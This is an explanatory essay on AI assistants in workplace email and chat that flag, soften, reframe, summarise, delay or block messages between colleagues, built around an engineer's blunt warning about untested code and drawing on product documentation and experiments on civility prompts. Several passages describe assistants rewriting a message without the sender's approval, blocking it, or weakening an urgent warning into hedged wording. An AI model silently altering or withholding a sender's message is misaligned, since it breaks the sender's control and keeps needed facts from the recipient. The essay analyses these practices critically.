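# Should AI assistants soften, reframe or block messages between colleagues?

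## Ways an assistant can step into a message between colleagues

An AI assistant in an email or chat program can read a message between colleagues and act on it before the recipient sees it. It can warn the sender that the wording sounds harsh, suggest kinder wording, rewrite the text or block the message. Software companies sell the gentler functions as writing help, and some workplace chat systems let an employer block messages that break its rules. Whether this is justified depends on what the assistant changes and who decided that it should.

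Take a software engineer who writes to a colleague:

> You merged without running the tests again, the third time this month. If this ships on Friday, payments will go down. It's careless and I'm not covering for you again.

Merging means adding one's changes to the code that the whole team shares, and the tests are automatic checks that the software still works. The engineer's three sentences contain a fact (three untested merges in a month), a warning (payments will fail if the code ships), a judgement ("careless") and a refusal (no more covering). The colleague can check the fact against the project's records. The warning is a prediction and the most urgent part of the message. Most readers would say the judgement is the rude part, though the colleague may have earned it. The refusal is about what the engineer will do next time, so the colleague can't check it against the records.

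Softening changes the tone of a message while aiming to keep its claims and requests. A softened version might read:

> It looks like the tests didn't run before this merge, which has come up a few times this month. I'm a bit worried that payments could go down if it ships on Friday. Could you take more care with this? I'd rather not cover for it again.

Even here the content has shifted: "the third time" has become "a few times", "will" has become "could", and the refusal is now a preference. Reframing goes further and changes how the message describes the problem, in this case from one person's fault to a shared task:

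> Three merges this month have gone in without a test run, and payments will go down if this one ships on Friday. How can we make sure the tests run before every merge, starting with this one?

The count and the warning survive at full strength. The judgement and the refusal are gone, and the colleague appears only as part of "we". If the assistant blocks the message instead, the engineer gets a notice and the colleague gets nothing at all, including the news about Friday:

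> We did not deliver this message. It may breach the company's standards of respectful communication. Please revise it and try again.

### Seven interventions and four facts about each

Seven interventions cover most of what an assistant could do with the engineer's message. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, measured by how much control over the outcome the sender loses. The deployer is whoever installs and configures the assistant, usually the employer. The vendor is the company that builds it and sets its default behaviour.

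| Intervention | Who switches it on | Who can override it | Who sees the original | Whose interest it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: a notice tells the sender that the wording may sound harsh | Sender, or vendor by default | Sender | Sender, and recipient if it goes out unchanged | Sender's |
| Suggest: the assistant offers other wording for a phrase or sentence | Sender, vendor or deployer | Sender | Sender, and recipient wherever the sender declines | Sender's, as the vendor imagines it |
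| Rewrite with approval: a new version goes out only if the sender accepts it | Sender, vendor or deployer | Sender | Sender alone | Sender's, as the vendor imagines it |
| Rewrite without approval: the text changes between sending and delivery | Deployer | Deployer | Sender, who may not know that the recipient has a different text | Deployer's, perhaps the recipient's |
| Filter or summarise: the assistant hides, condenses or interprets the message on the recipient's screen | Recipient or deployer | Recipient, if the original stays within reach | Sender, and recipient on request | Recipient's, if the recipient chose it |
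| Delay: the message waits for a set time or for a reviewer | Sender or deployer | Sender after the wait, or the reviewer | Sender, any reviewer and, later, the recipient | Sender's if it prevents regret, otherwise the deployer's |
| Block: the message never arrives | Deployer | Deployer's administrator | Sender, perhaps an administrator | Deployer's, and supposedly the recipient's |

The answers in the table are typical, and real installations differ from them. A summary that the recipient asked for is a much milder intervention than its place in the table suggests. The placement is right when an employer imposes the summary and the recipient can't read the original.

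Often neither colleague switched the assistant on. Android Authority reported that Gmail's drafting and polishing tools were on by default for business customers who had bought Google's AI add-ons. Stanford University's *Reclaim Your Time* told staff and students that new AI features in the chat program Slack would turn on automatically on 25 March 2026. By contrast, Atlassian describes a manager who built an agent to review their own Slack messages and flag habits such as one-word replies to junior staff or not thanking people after a success. Both arrangements can flag the same sentence, but the manager wrote the standard used to review their own messages.

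Someone outside the conversation can also see the original message. According to Google (2024), when a user reports a message in Google Chat, an administrator can read it and up to five preceding messages in a console that also holds quarantined Gmail messages. If an engineer's message ends up there, someone with some power over the engineer's job can read it.

As for whose interest the assistant serves, the standard academic definition builds in an answer. Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), defined their subject as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages "on behalf of a communicator", to achieve that person's communication or interpersonal goals. They sorted such systems along several dimensions:

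- magnitude, from a spelling correction to an entirely new message
- the medium (text, audio or video)
- the goal the system optimises for, such as seeming trustworthy or dominant
- autonomy, meaning how far the system can act without the sender's supervision
- role, meaning whom the system works for, with sender and receiver as the examples

Hancock and colleagues' definition covers systems that act on behalf of someone in the conversation, so it fits flags, suggestions, approved rewrites and summaries the recipient requested well. It doesn't cover an employer's block, because the employer is neither sender nor receiver and nobody in the conversation asked for the block. Hancock and colleagues also left out email filters and other classifiers, arguing that these support communication only indirectly and would make the field too large to study. An unapproved rewrite is harder to classify,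 because it modifies a message, as the definition requires, but perhaps not on behalf of anyone who is communicating.

Even a tool that clearly works for the sender may also serve someone else's interests. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), Hancock asked whether an agent that belongs to Google might have an interest "adverse to my interest". The question matters more when an employer pays for and configures the assistant.

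### From chili peppers to rewrite buttons

Software that comments on the tone of email is about 25 years old. In September 2000, Qualcomm released version 5.0 of its email program Eudora with a feature called MoodWatch, which scanned messages for things the writer might regret and gave "one last chance to think it over" (News On 6, 2000). MoodWatch marked outgoing and incoming mail with one, two or three red chili peppers. If an outgoing message got three, a box advised the sender to tone it down, but the sender could still click "send anyway".

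The feature was not very good at spotting offensive messages. In Salon's *How stupid can an e-mail program be?* (2000), Peter Sussman reported that it put chilies on a neighbour's note about an error in their property taxes and on a friend's tip about a healthcare documentary, but left some racial slurs unmarked. Sussman had already switched the feature off, which stopped the warnings on his outgoing mail, but chilies kept appearing on mail from other people. This may be because the warnings and the ratings had separate controls, as Low End Mac described in the later version 5.1.

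David Kaufer, an English professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the first MoodWatch dictionary as a summer job. He collected phrases from alt.flame, an online group whose members traded insults for show, by reading a few hundred messages at a time into a program and coding the patterns. Qualcomm devised the scoring, in which some vulgar words could earn chilies on a single appearance and merely suspicious phrases counted for more as they accumulated. The scores could be odd. In Kastner and Kaufer (2004), an interview in *Inventory*, Jeffrey Kastner reported that "The doctor examined his tongue" received three chilies, while a sentence calling someone a liar, a cheat and a disgrace to the human race received none.

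Kaufer pointed out that the insults that do the most psychological damage would probably mean nothing to an outsider, because they draw on a shared history. The engineer's message, for example, contains no vulgar word, and much of its sting comes from "again", which hurts only because both people remember the earlier occasions.

Kaufer meant MoodWatch to make senders aware of how they might sound, with no power to regulate them. But Kaufer also told Kastner of "serious ethical reservations" about any machine that evaluates human communication, and noted that people often use systems in ways their designers never intended. MoodWatch already did more than make senders aware, since the chilies on incoming mail gave recipients a judgment of a message before they opened it.

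Later tools began to supply the words. Gmail started offering ready-made replies, and Boomerang's Respondable advised people on striking the right tone with their boss. Hancock and colleagues cite both as early cases of AI-mediated communication. In 2019 Grammarly, a company that sells writing software, released a tone detector, which it said combined rules with machine learning to judge word choice, phrasing, punctuation and capitalisation. It then added three kinds of rewrites for individual sentences. *Grammarly Announces New Tone Rewrite Suggestions*, published by MarTech Series, describes one kind, "positive reframing", as meant to shift attention from the problem to the solution. In Grammarly's own example, "We are unsure of the potential impact of this project" becomes "We need to find out the potential impact of this project", which replaces an admission of uncertainty with a task.

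Rewriting tools then came to phones and office suites. Apple introduced Writing Tools, which could make a passage more friendly or professional, with iOS 18.1 and its Mac counterpart. In October 2024 Google (2024) added a Polish shortcut to Gmail that revised drafts of twelve words or more with one keystroke. MoodWatch had left users to find better wording themselves, but with these tools a sender can accept better wording without working out what was wrong with the original.

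### What the tools do in late 2026

In Outlook, the sender opens Coaching by Copilot from the toolbar and gets advice on tone, clarity and "reader sentiment". The sender can copy in individual suggestions or press a button that applies them all and regenerates the email. Gmail's "Help me write" offers Formalize, Friendly and Shorten, and accepts plain-language instructions. Google says it also has undo and redo buttons for moving between drafts. Webex, a workplace chat program, requires the most steps of the three. According to Webex's *Rewrite your messages with AI Assistant*, the sender picks a tone, generates a preview, clicks to update or cancel, and then sends the message separately.

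Apple is moving from preset rewriting buttons to requests made through Siri. For macOS 27, Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac* still lists Friendly, Professional and Concise, but directs users of the new Siri AI to Write with Siri. On the iPhone, 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) found that the old panel of buttons had gone. People can now select text and ask Siri how it sounds or ask for a friendlier version, as MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27* describes. Automatic proofreading covers spelling and grammar as they type.

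Grammarly, now part of Superhuman, still shows an emoji for the tone it detects. According to Grammarly, the detector needs at least 150 characters. The engineer's message has 168 and would be too short without its last sentence. Paying users can accept tone changes one sentence at a time. Superhuman's *Radical Candor* also describes an agent for difficult feedback. At the sender's request, it rewrites an email that seems too harsh or too unclear.

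Slack's assistant, Slackbot, drafts messages and adjusts their tone. Slack's *AI Message Writer* (2026) tells users to review every draft before sending it, warns that AI cannot make judgement calls about "relationship nuance", and recommends writing sensitive messages by hand. The engineer's message is highly sensitive, so that last recommendation applies to it.

Going by these published instructions, none of the six products changes a message's tone unless the sender requests or accepts the change. In *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026) note that users can accept or reject the recommendations of every commercial assistant they cite, including those of Apple and Grammarly. But a hurried sender can apply every suggestion in Outlook with one click, without comparing the versions. In an experiment with 408 participants, Hagedorn and colleagues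 found that revised messages changed recipients' impressions of the sender and how willing recipients were to make concessions. The messages came from online negotiations, and colleagues who know each other well may be harder to sway.

Slack also has AI features for recipients. A person puzzled by a message can choose "Explain message" to get the assistant's interpretation of its tone and intent. Stanford University's *Stanford Slack AI* tells users that nobody else will know they asked, and cautions that the assistant sometimes misreads tone. Slack can also summarise whole channels, with links back to the source messages. The engineer might never learn that the colleague read a summary that left out the refusal.

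Administrators can also set up blocking. In *Zoom Chat Filter*, a Zoom employee told ZoomQuestioneer in 2022 that account owners can write policies to identify and block "unwanted and/or inappropriate messages" in the company's chat product.

Some software also alters messages without asking the sender, but it does so to protect sensitive data. Salesforce's *Block Sensitive Data in a Chat Session* describes a customer-service chat, since scheduled for retirement, that replaced any text matching a set pattern before it left the customer's device. A developer's forum post, *Blocking/Modifying In-Meeting Chat Messages via DLP Webhook Integration*, quotes Zoom documentation under which meeting messages may be "blocked, modified, or removed" if they break rules against leaking data.

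Office software commonly flags messages, suggests changes and rewrites text with the sender's approval, and it now also summarizes messages for recipients. Employers can turn on blocking. Enforced cooling-off periods for harsh messages and secret rewriting of a sender's tone are still proposals, although most of the technology needed for secret rewriting already exists.

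## Incivility, conflict and the case for intervening

Tone tools make sense only if harsh messages between colleagues do some damage. Researchers have studied the milder kind of harshness, which they call workplace incivility, since the late 1990s. Andersson and Pearson, in *Tit for tat?* (1999), defined it as "low-intensity deviant behavior with ambiguous intent to harm the target", where "deviant" means only that the behaviour breaks a workplace's norms of mutual respect.

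The engineer's "careless" fits most of this definition. It is mild, and the colleague can't tell whether the engineer meant to be hurtful or only wanted the tests run. Whether it breaks a norm depends on the team, since some software teams talk like this every day and others never do.

Yao, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace*, distinguish incivility from several worse forms of mistreatment. Bullying is more severe and persistent, as when someone humiliates a colleague in front of the team week after week. Undermining has a clear aim, such as ruining a colleague's reputation by falsely telling a manager that the colleague never tests anything. Sexual harassment involves sexual violations. Abusive supervision comes from a boss, whereas incivility can come from anyone. Incivility can also be passive, as when people ignore a colleague or pay them little attention.

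Blunt criticism and disagreement are not necessarily mistreatment. "You merged without running the tests" is blunt, but if it is true, the colleague ought to hear it. "A change this small doesn't need tests" would be a disagreement. Phrasing can make either uncivil, and researchers differ on who decides when it has. According to *Two-dimensional assessments of civility and incivility at work*, the recipient's experience ultimately determines whether a behaviour was uncivil. That is hard to reconcile with Andersson and Pearson's appeal to shared norms, because an easily offended recipient could then make any accurate criticism count as uncivil. An assistant built to protect recipients' feelings would flag more true statements than one built around a team's norms.

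### Conflict about the work and conflict about the person

Researchers also sort conflicts by subject. Task conflict is disagreement about the work, and relationship conflict is friction between people. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) gives judgements and the interpretation of facts as examples of task conflict, and personal taste and interpersonal style as examples of relationship conflict. The usual questionnaires ask team members how often they disagree about the work and how much anger or friction there is in the group.

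The engineer's message contains both types of conflict. The three untested merges and the warning about Friday concern the work, while "careless" concerns the colleague. The refusal to cover again belongs to both types, because it redistributes work and withdraws a favour. Later researchers separated out a third type, process conflict, over how a team carries out its tasks and who should do what. Much of the engineer's complaint fits this type, since it is about running tests before merging and who cleans up when somebody doesn't.

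In the 1990s many researchers came to believe that task conflict could help a team by making people examine the problem, while relationship conflict only distracted them. If that were right, an assistant could simply keep the dispute about testing and remove the insult. Three meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies, have tested the idea. De Dreu and Weingart's was the first. *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) covered 116 studies, and *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026) covered 268 samples. The table gives the average correlation between each type of conflict and team performance. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse.

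| Meta-analysis | Task conflict | Relationship conflict | Process conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −.23 | −.22 | not separated |
| de Wit and colleagues | −.01 | −.16 | −.15 |
| Yuan and colleagues | −.09 | −.28 | −.33 |

The newest figures only partly support the older belief. Relationship conflict is associated with worse performance than task conflict is, but task conflict doesn't help on average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −.48 and .30 in 80% of settings, so in some settings teams that argue more about the work do better. None of these associations is large. A correlation of −.28 accounts for about 8% of the differences in performance between teams.

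For a message like the engineer's, the overlap between task and relationship conflict matters more than the averages. De Dreu and Weingart found that the two tend to occur together, with a correlation of .54. Where they were only weakly linked, task conflict had a correlation of −.10 with performance, compared with −.35 where they were strongly linked. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. De Dreu and Weingart suggest that a weak link may reflect trust within the team, and trusting teams may handle arguments better for reasons unrelated to wording. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for taking "careless" out and leaving the merges in, because an assistant can remove the insult without adding trust.

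All of these figures have two other limits. Poor performance can itself cause conflict, when people on a failing project start blaming each other. The studies also compare whole teams, while the engineer and the colleague are a pair, and Yuan and colleagues warn against applying their results to pairs.

### Four premises

The case for intervening has four premises:

1. Incivility does real harm.
2. Much of it is unintended.
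3. Changing the wording reduces the harm.
4. An assistant can tell which messages need changing.

Even if all four claims are true, they don't establish which intervention to use. Unintended rudeness, for example, is a much stronger reason to warn senders than to override them.

### How much harm incivility does

In the clearest experiment, reported in *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez and colleagues recruited 72 neonatal intensive care staff from four Israeli hospitals and formed 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses. Each team treated a mannequin representing a premature baby whose condition was rapidly getting worse. The teams believed a visiting American expert was watching by webcam, but the expert was an actor, and the comments they heard over the phone were recordings.

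Some teams heard the expert say that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Partway through the exercise he added that medical staff like those he had observed there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other teams heard neutral comments. Three judges, who didn't know which comments each team had heard, then rated every participant from 1 to 5.

Staff who had heard the rude comments scored 2.6 for diagnosis, against 3.2 for the others, and 2.8 against 3.3 for carrying out procedures. The widest gap was in spotting cardiac tamponade, a build-up of fluid that presses on the heart (2.15 against 3.18). The exposed teams also shared less information and asked each other for help less often. Riskin and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in scores.

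Rudeness alone explained about 12% of the variation in performance. In their discussion, Riskin and colleagues attribute 52% of the variation in diagnosis and 43% in procedures to rudeness, but those figures come from a model that also includes information-sharing and help-seeking. The judges who scored performance also scored information-sharing and help-seeking, with a single question for each, so part of the fit may come from their general impression of a participant's work. The main comparison also treats the 72 people as independent, although they worked in 24 teams, and this probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

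These findings may not fully carry over to messages between colleagues, because the insults were spoken and came from an outside authority. Riskin and colleagues suggest that rudeness from a colleague might do even more damage, but they didn't test this. The bigger difference is that the expert's insults deliberately contained no information about the team's performance, so an assistant could have deleted them without anyone losing anything, whereas the engineer's rude sentence comes with a warning about payments.

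Surveys reach many more people but provide weaker evidence about causes. Yao and colleagues pooled 105 samples totaling 51,008 participants. They cite research that links incivility to lower job satisfaction, worse well-being and stronger intentions to quit. They also cite an estimate that more than 70% of employees experience incivility, which includes people who experience it only rarely.

Yao and colleagues give two reasons why such mild behaviour matters. Victims can't be sure what the other person meant, so they keep turning it over in their minds, and company rules mostly punish severe mistreatment, leaving them little recourse. *Workplace Incivility, Bullying, and Mental Health-Related Outcomes Among University Faculty* describes a survey that fits this account. American academics answered at two points in time, and negative brooding about work helped to explain the link between incivility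 and outcomes such as burnout. However, unhappy people may also notice rudeness more readily, so part of the link may run the other way.

Rudeness can harm the sender too. *Observing Workplace Incivility* (Reich and Hershcovis, 2014) reports two studies in which people who witnessed incivility tended to punish the person responsible. In one of them, 48 participants worked alongside hired actors. If the engineer posts the message in a team channel, a warning beforehand might protect the engineer as much as the colleague.

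The harm is real enough to justify some intervention. But only the hospital experiment shows that rudeness causes it, and that experiment did not test rewording.

### How much of it is unintended

The definition of incivility includes ambiguous intent, but that means only that the recipient can't tell what the sender intended. It doesn't show how often senders mean what they write.

Email makes accidental rudeness likely. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) reports five experiments on how well people convey tone without gesture, emphasis or intonation. Participants tended to overestimate how well they could communicate over email. The last two experiments suggested that this happens because people find it hard to step outside their own perspective. Writers "hear" a sentence in the tone they intend and forget that the reader has only the words. The engineer may hear "I'm not covering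 for you again" as a friend's weary joke, while the colleague reads it as a threat.

The best argument for flagging a message is that most senders who have misjudged its tone would probably want to know. But Kruger and colleagues studied misjudged tone and did not measure how much rudeness at work is accidental.

Yao and colleagues give a reason to expect that some of it isn't. They adopt the theory that people direct incivility at those who seem unlikely to defend themselves, and they found that gender, race, rank and time in the job help predict who experiences it. They add that people may choose their targets without being aware of their own prejudices. A flag about wording wouldn't reveal this unintended bias, because each message might look ordinary on its own and the bias would lie in who receives the curt ones.

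The engineer probably chose the word "careless" deliberately. A notice that it may sound harsh would give the engineer no new information, though it may still cause a pause. The experiments on prompts bear on whether such pauses reduce rude messages. Anything stronger than a notice would have to be justified by the interests of the colleague or the team, because the engineer has made no mistake to correct.

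### Whether kinder wording reduces the harm

The negotiation experiment by Hagedorn and colleagues gives some direct evidence that wording matters. De Dreu and Weingart also cite research in which teams that voiced disagreements more collaboratively were less likely to be harmed by conflict, but the people in those teams chose their own words. They may have argued collaboratively because they respected each other, and software that rewords messages doesn't necessarily create that respect.

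The harder problem is that a polite message can leave the dispute unresolved. The softened version from the previous section stings less, but the engineer still thinks the colleague is careless, the colleague may still think that small changes don't need tests, and neither has learned this about the other. The message may still hurt somewhat, because being told about three untested merges is unpleasant in any wording. If the engineer stays angry, the anger can also show in behavior that no writing tool can affect, such as ignoring the colleague in meetings.

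Softening could make the dispute harder to settle. Yuan and colleagues found that relationship conflict did less damage in teams whose members perceived it similarly, and they encourage managers to bring conflicts into the open when members see them differently. An assistant that hides the engineer's anger does the opposite, because the engineer knows there is a serious rift while the colleague sees a minor request. The finding is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Yuan and colleagues tested it alongside other factors. De Dreu and Weingart cite research suggesting that relationship conflict is best avoided, which would favour leaving "careless" out. The engineer could follow both pieces of advice by dropping the insult but still saying plainly that this has become a problem between them.

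Defenders of softening can reply that it only has to keep the argument from getting worse, so that the two people can settle it later. Andersson and Pearson described how incivility might spiral, with each rude act provoking another until it reaches a tipping point and becomes open aggression. The colleague might answer "careless" with a remark about the engineer's own missed deadlines, and the two might then stop discussing the tests. Yuan and colleagues likewise warn that conflict can spiral out of control when people turn task disagreements into personal ones, and they call for managers to step in early.

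Rudeness tends to go both ways. *An "I" for an "I"*, a meta-analysis of 76 samples with 35,344 workers, found a correlation of .61 between experiencing incivility and being uncivil oneself. Even a correlation this high could arise because some offices are ruder than others, without any one message provoking the next. It is less settled whether retaliation grows more severe. Whitson and colleagues (2019) noted that some theories predict replies in kind and others predict escalation, and that to their knowledge nobody had formally tested which describes workplaces better. *Death-spiraling within organizations*, a research summary from ScienceForWork, reports that people are likely to answer at the same level but almost as likely to escalate. It adds that the cycle may end if one side breaks from it.

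The reply has some force even if escalation isn't certain. Softening the first message lets one side interrupt the conflict, and does little harm if the facts survive. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it. In a preliminary analysis of studies that measured conflict more than once, Yuan and colleagues found that the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time. The engineer's message is also about the third untested merge in a month. If an assistant had smoothed over complaints about the first two, it might have contributed to the third. This dispute also has a Friday deadline, and the weaker warning in the softened version may calm the colleague but waste the time left before then.

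The premise therefore holds only in part. Better wording can make the message less hurtful and perhaps prevent a worse reply, provided that it keeps the warning and the two colleagues still talk about testing. This supports changing a word or two in the engineer's message, but not blocking it, which would stop the conversation along with the insult.

### Whether an assistant can pick the right messages

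Ordinary detection errors depend partly on whose standard of civility the assistant applies. A separate difficulty is that incivility is defined by the sender's intent and the team's norms, and the text of a message often contains neither. The assistant may not know that the engineer and the colleague have joked like this for years, or that they stopped last month.

Recognising that a message is rude also doesn't settle whether to change it. If the engineer insulted the colleague every day for a month, the messages could amount to bullying, and the colleague would need the originals as evidence for a complaint. An assistant that judged each message separately could soften them all and leave the colleague without that evidence.

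## Prompts and suggestions that leave the sender in charge

An assistant that can't tell an insult from an old joke can ask the sender. The engineer knows how the two colleagues usually talk and whether "careless" was deliberate. If the engineer decides, a mistaken prompt only delays the message by a few seconds.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this kind of influence a nudge. They define a nudge as a change to the setting in which people choose that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, place nudges on a scale from persuasion, which offers reasons, to coercion, which uses threats. They add that people can avoid a nudge only if they know about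 it. A visible notice with a "send anyway" button meets these conditions, but an employer's block doesn't, because it removes the option of sending.

A notice that asks a sender to reconsider a message, and leaves the choice with the sender, is a civility prompt. It can take three forms, which often appear together:

- A pause shows the message again and asks whether the sender wants to change anything. It is meant for people who write in anger and would think better of it a minute later, much like a cooling-off period before a purchase.
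- A warning with a reason names the problem, for example that "careless" may sound like an attack on the person. It gives the sender information, so it helps only senders who didn't already have it.
- An offered rewrite supplies other words. It is meant for people who would like to be kinder but are in a hurry or can't find the phrasing.

According to Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, many nudges work through features that people don't think they care about, such as which option is the default. A finished rewrite above a large "Accept" button probably gets some of its influence this way. A tired engineer might click it without noticing that "will go down" has become "could go down".

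A pause might be enough if the engineer wrote in anger. If the engineer regrets the insult but still wants the news about Friday to alarm the colleague, a rewrite would be more useful.

### Asking people to look again

The largest test of a pause took place on Twitter, now X, in early 2021. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a six-week randomised trial of 219,052 users. When a user pressed "Reply", a program estimated how likely the text was to contain harmful content, such as threats, sexual harassment or attacks on an individual. If the estimate passed a threshold, users in the treatment group saw their reply again, with a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it and buttons to send, edit or delete it. In the control group, the reply went out without a prompt. The program checked only English replies to other people and interrupted each user at most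 twice a day.

Most of the replies it flagged were blatantly toxic. Before the trial, raters reviewed 1,929 tweets that would have triggered the prompt, with five raters per tweet, and the majority judged 95% of the tweets toxic. The engineer's message would probably not have triggered the prompt.

Users in the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20 in the control group. Their total number of replies did not change significantly. The table shows what happened to every 100 replies that triggered the prompt.

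| What the user did | Replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Revised it, and it became less offensive | 8 |
| Revised it, and it stayed about as offensive | 13 |
| Revised it, and it became more offensive | 1 |

The bottom three rows are estimates. Katsaros and colleagues compared the first and final versions of 100 revised tweets and judged the final version less offensive in 37% of cases, equally offensive in 60% and more offensive in 3%. Some users had only put an asterisk in a swear word, and 23% had made no real change to the offensive part.

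The prompt therefore stopped or improved about 17 replies in 100. The overall reduction was smaller because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Users in the control group sent about six offensive replies each but wrote only about two that qualified for a prompt, probably because of the daily limit.

The prompt also seems to have affected what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer treated users wrote a second reply that qualified for the prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The discussion section gives 20% for five or more, but the published counts, 8,232 users against 9,450, support the lower figure.) Some users may have become more considerate, while others may have learned what triggered the prompt, since replies with swear words masked by asterisks might also fall below the threshold.

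Of the replies to tweets that triggered a prompt, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% in the control group. This fits the idea that one rude message provokes another, but the difference is only two replies in a thousand.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", who post in the heat of the moment and later regret it. They expected treated users to delete fewer tweets afterwards, but that didn't happen. The measure counted deletions of every kind, about 18 per user, so it could easily have missed a small drop in deletions of regretted insults. Still, the trial doesn't show that the prompt worked by preventing regret.

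The prompt also became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after that. The first prompt was about as effective for people who triggered only one as for people who triggered five or more.

Twitter funded the trial and employed all three researchers at the time. The researchers didn't ask users how the prompt felt, and they suggest that someone responding to an attack might see the prompt as an obstacle to self-defence. The engineer, who has already covered for the colleague, might feel similarly.

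### Offering words, and offering advice

Twitter's prompt left users to find better wording themselves. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested an assistant that supplied it. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who didn't, for an anonymous online chat. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model. The assistant stepped in at that person's first message of more than four words and at every other turn after that, whether or not the message was rude. It offered three alternatives:

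- a restatement, which repeats the other person's main point to show that the sender has understood it
- a validation, which accepts that the other person may hold a different view, as in "I can see you care a lot about this issue"
- a politer version of what the sender wrote

The sender could choose a suggested version, edit it or send the original. Senders accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time, and the politer version was somewhat more popular than the other two.

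The senders' partners gained most. When senders had received at least one suggestion, their partners rated the quality of the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the assistant. This measure covered how respected and understood they felt. Partners' willingness to respect political opponents in general also rose by about 2.5 points, and by about 6 points in chats long enough for all four planned suggestions. The 6-point figure is less certain because only 44% of participants were in chats that long, and it relies on the assumption that the suggestions didn't influence who stayed.

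Senders didn't find the conversation any better, although they too became more willing to respect opponents. Chats with the assistant didn't change people's views on guns any more than ordinary chats did. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

So a tool that works for the sender can mainly benefit the recipient. That is a point in favour of suggestions between colleagues, because the colleague gains something and the engineer keeps control. But the experiment measured how people felt about a conversation in which they didn't have to decide anything. A colleague could feel respected and still not run the tests the engineer needs before Friday.

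Restating and validating also fit the engineer's message poorly, though politeness transfers directly. Both are ways of answering someone, and the engineer is raising the subject. "I know you've been under pressure to ship" might work as validation, but only if it is true, and the assistant may have no way of knowing.

Argyle and colleagues checked whether the suggestions changed the content by sorting messages into topics, such as background checks or school safety, and found that the mix of topics stayed the same. This is a weak test for a workplace message, because "payments will go down" and "payments could go down" are on the same topic. The accepted suggestions also contained more hedges than the originals, and a hedge would weaken the warning about Friday.

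An assistant can also give advice and leave the writing to the sender. Hagedorn and colleagues tested this with 1,532 writers in two experiments in 2023. The writers, all native English speakers living in the UK, imagined haggling with a bicycle shop over the price, warranty and delivery time of a repair. Each wrote one sentence telling the shop how they felt about its offers so far. The assistant then advised some writers to sound friendlier to make a good impression, and others to sound more assertive to get a better offer.

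Just under half of the writers chose to change their sentence. They did so more often when the assistant had read the sentence and recommended the opposite tone (57% and 58% in the two experiments) than when it gave the same advice without reading it (36% and 40%). Highlighting the most problematic word made no consistent difference. Writers did not prefer advice to be friendly, and in the second experiment they were more likely to revise when told to be assertive.

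The 408 recipients in the follow-up study played the part of the shop and rated messages on a nine-point scale, without knowing about the assistant. Friendlier revisions raised their willingness to work with the customer again from about 3.8 to about 4.6, in line with the assistant's promise. Assertive revisions made recipients less willing to make concessions, the opposite of what had been promised. Those ratings fell from about 5.2 to 4.7 when the assistant had read the original sentence and to 4.2 when it hadn't.

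About half the writers who received the assertive advice followed it, and many of them made their own position worse by doing so. Leaving the sender in charge doesn't protect them from bad advice, especially about how somebody else will react. The engineer would have even less chance of spotting the mistake, because they would never see how the colleague would have reacted to the version they didn't send.

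The result gives some support to dropping "careless" if the engineer wants cooperation, but it is less useful as a guide to wording the warning. Earlier research had found that anger can win concessions in negotiations because it signals that the angry person won't accept a bad deal. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that their recipients may have ignored such signals because they didn't have to reach an agreement. The engineer's colleague does have something at stake, and may not realize the engineer is serious about Friday if the warning sounds friendly.

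The experiments suggest that senders change more when they get more help. Twitter users revised 22% of prompted replies without any help, about half of the bicycle customers changed their sentence after advice, and senders in the gun-control chats accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. However, the Twitter users were having real arguments, while the others had agreed to take part in research and had little reason to insist on their own words. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of success, since people accept bad suggestions too.

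### How a prompt becomes pressure

A prompt can become a burden even if the sender can always send the original message. This can happen, for example, if the standard for sending a message without a prompt rises.

In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage intellectual humility, which means acknowledging the limits of what one knows. They regard this as a higher standard than civility, which can hide justified anger or steer people away from difficult subjects. Their participants discussed abortion, climate change or immigration on a mock social media site, where a language model classed each comment as humble, neutral or arrogant. Humble comments appeared immediately. If a comment was neutral or arrogant, the participant received personalized feedback and a suggested revision, and could then post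 the original, the revision or a mix of the two.

Posts by people who received this feedback became humbler by about 0.25 on a scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble). D'Alonzo and colleagues compare this to one arrogant post in four becoming neutral. The feedback did not significantly change how much people posted or how humble they considered themselves. The analysis covered 355 people, who knew that everyone they talked to was a bot.

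The improvement may be partly an artefact, because the same model, GPT-4.1, chose which comments needed feedback, wrote the suggestions and scored the results. When a participant pasted in a suggestion, GPT-4.1 was scoring the humility of text it had written.

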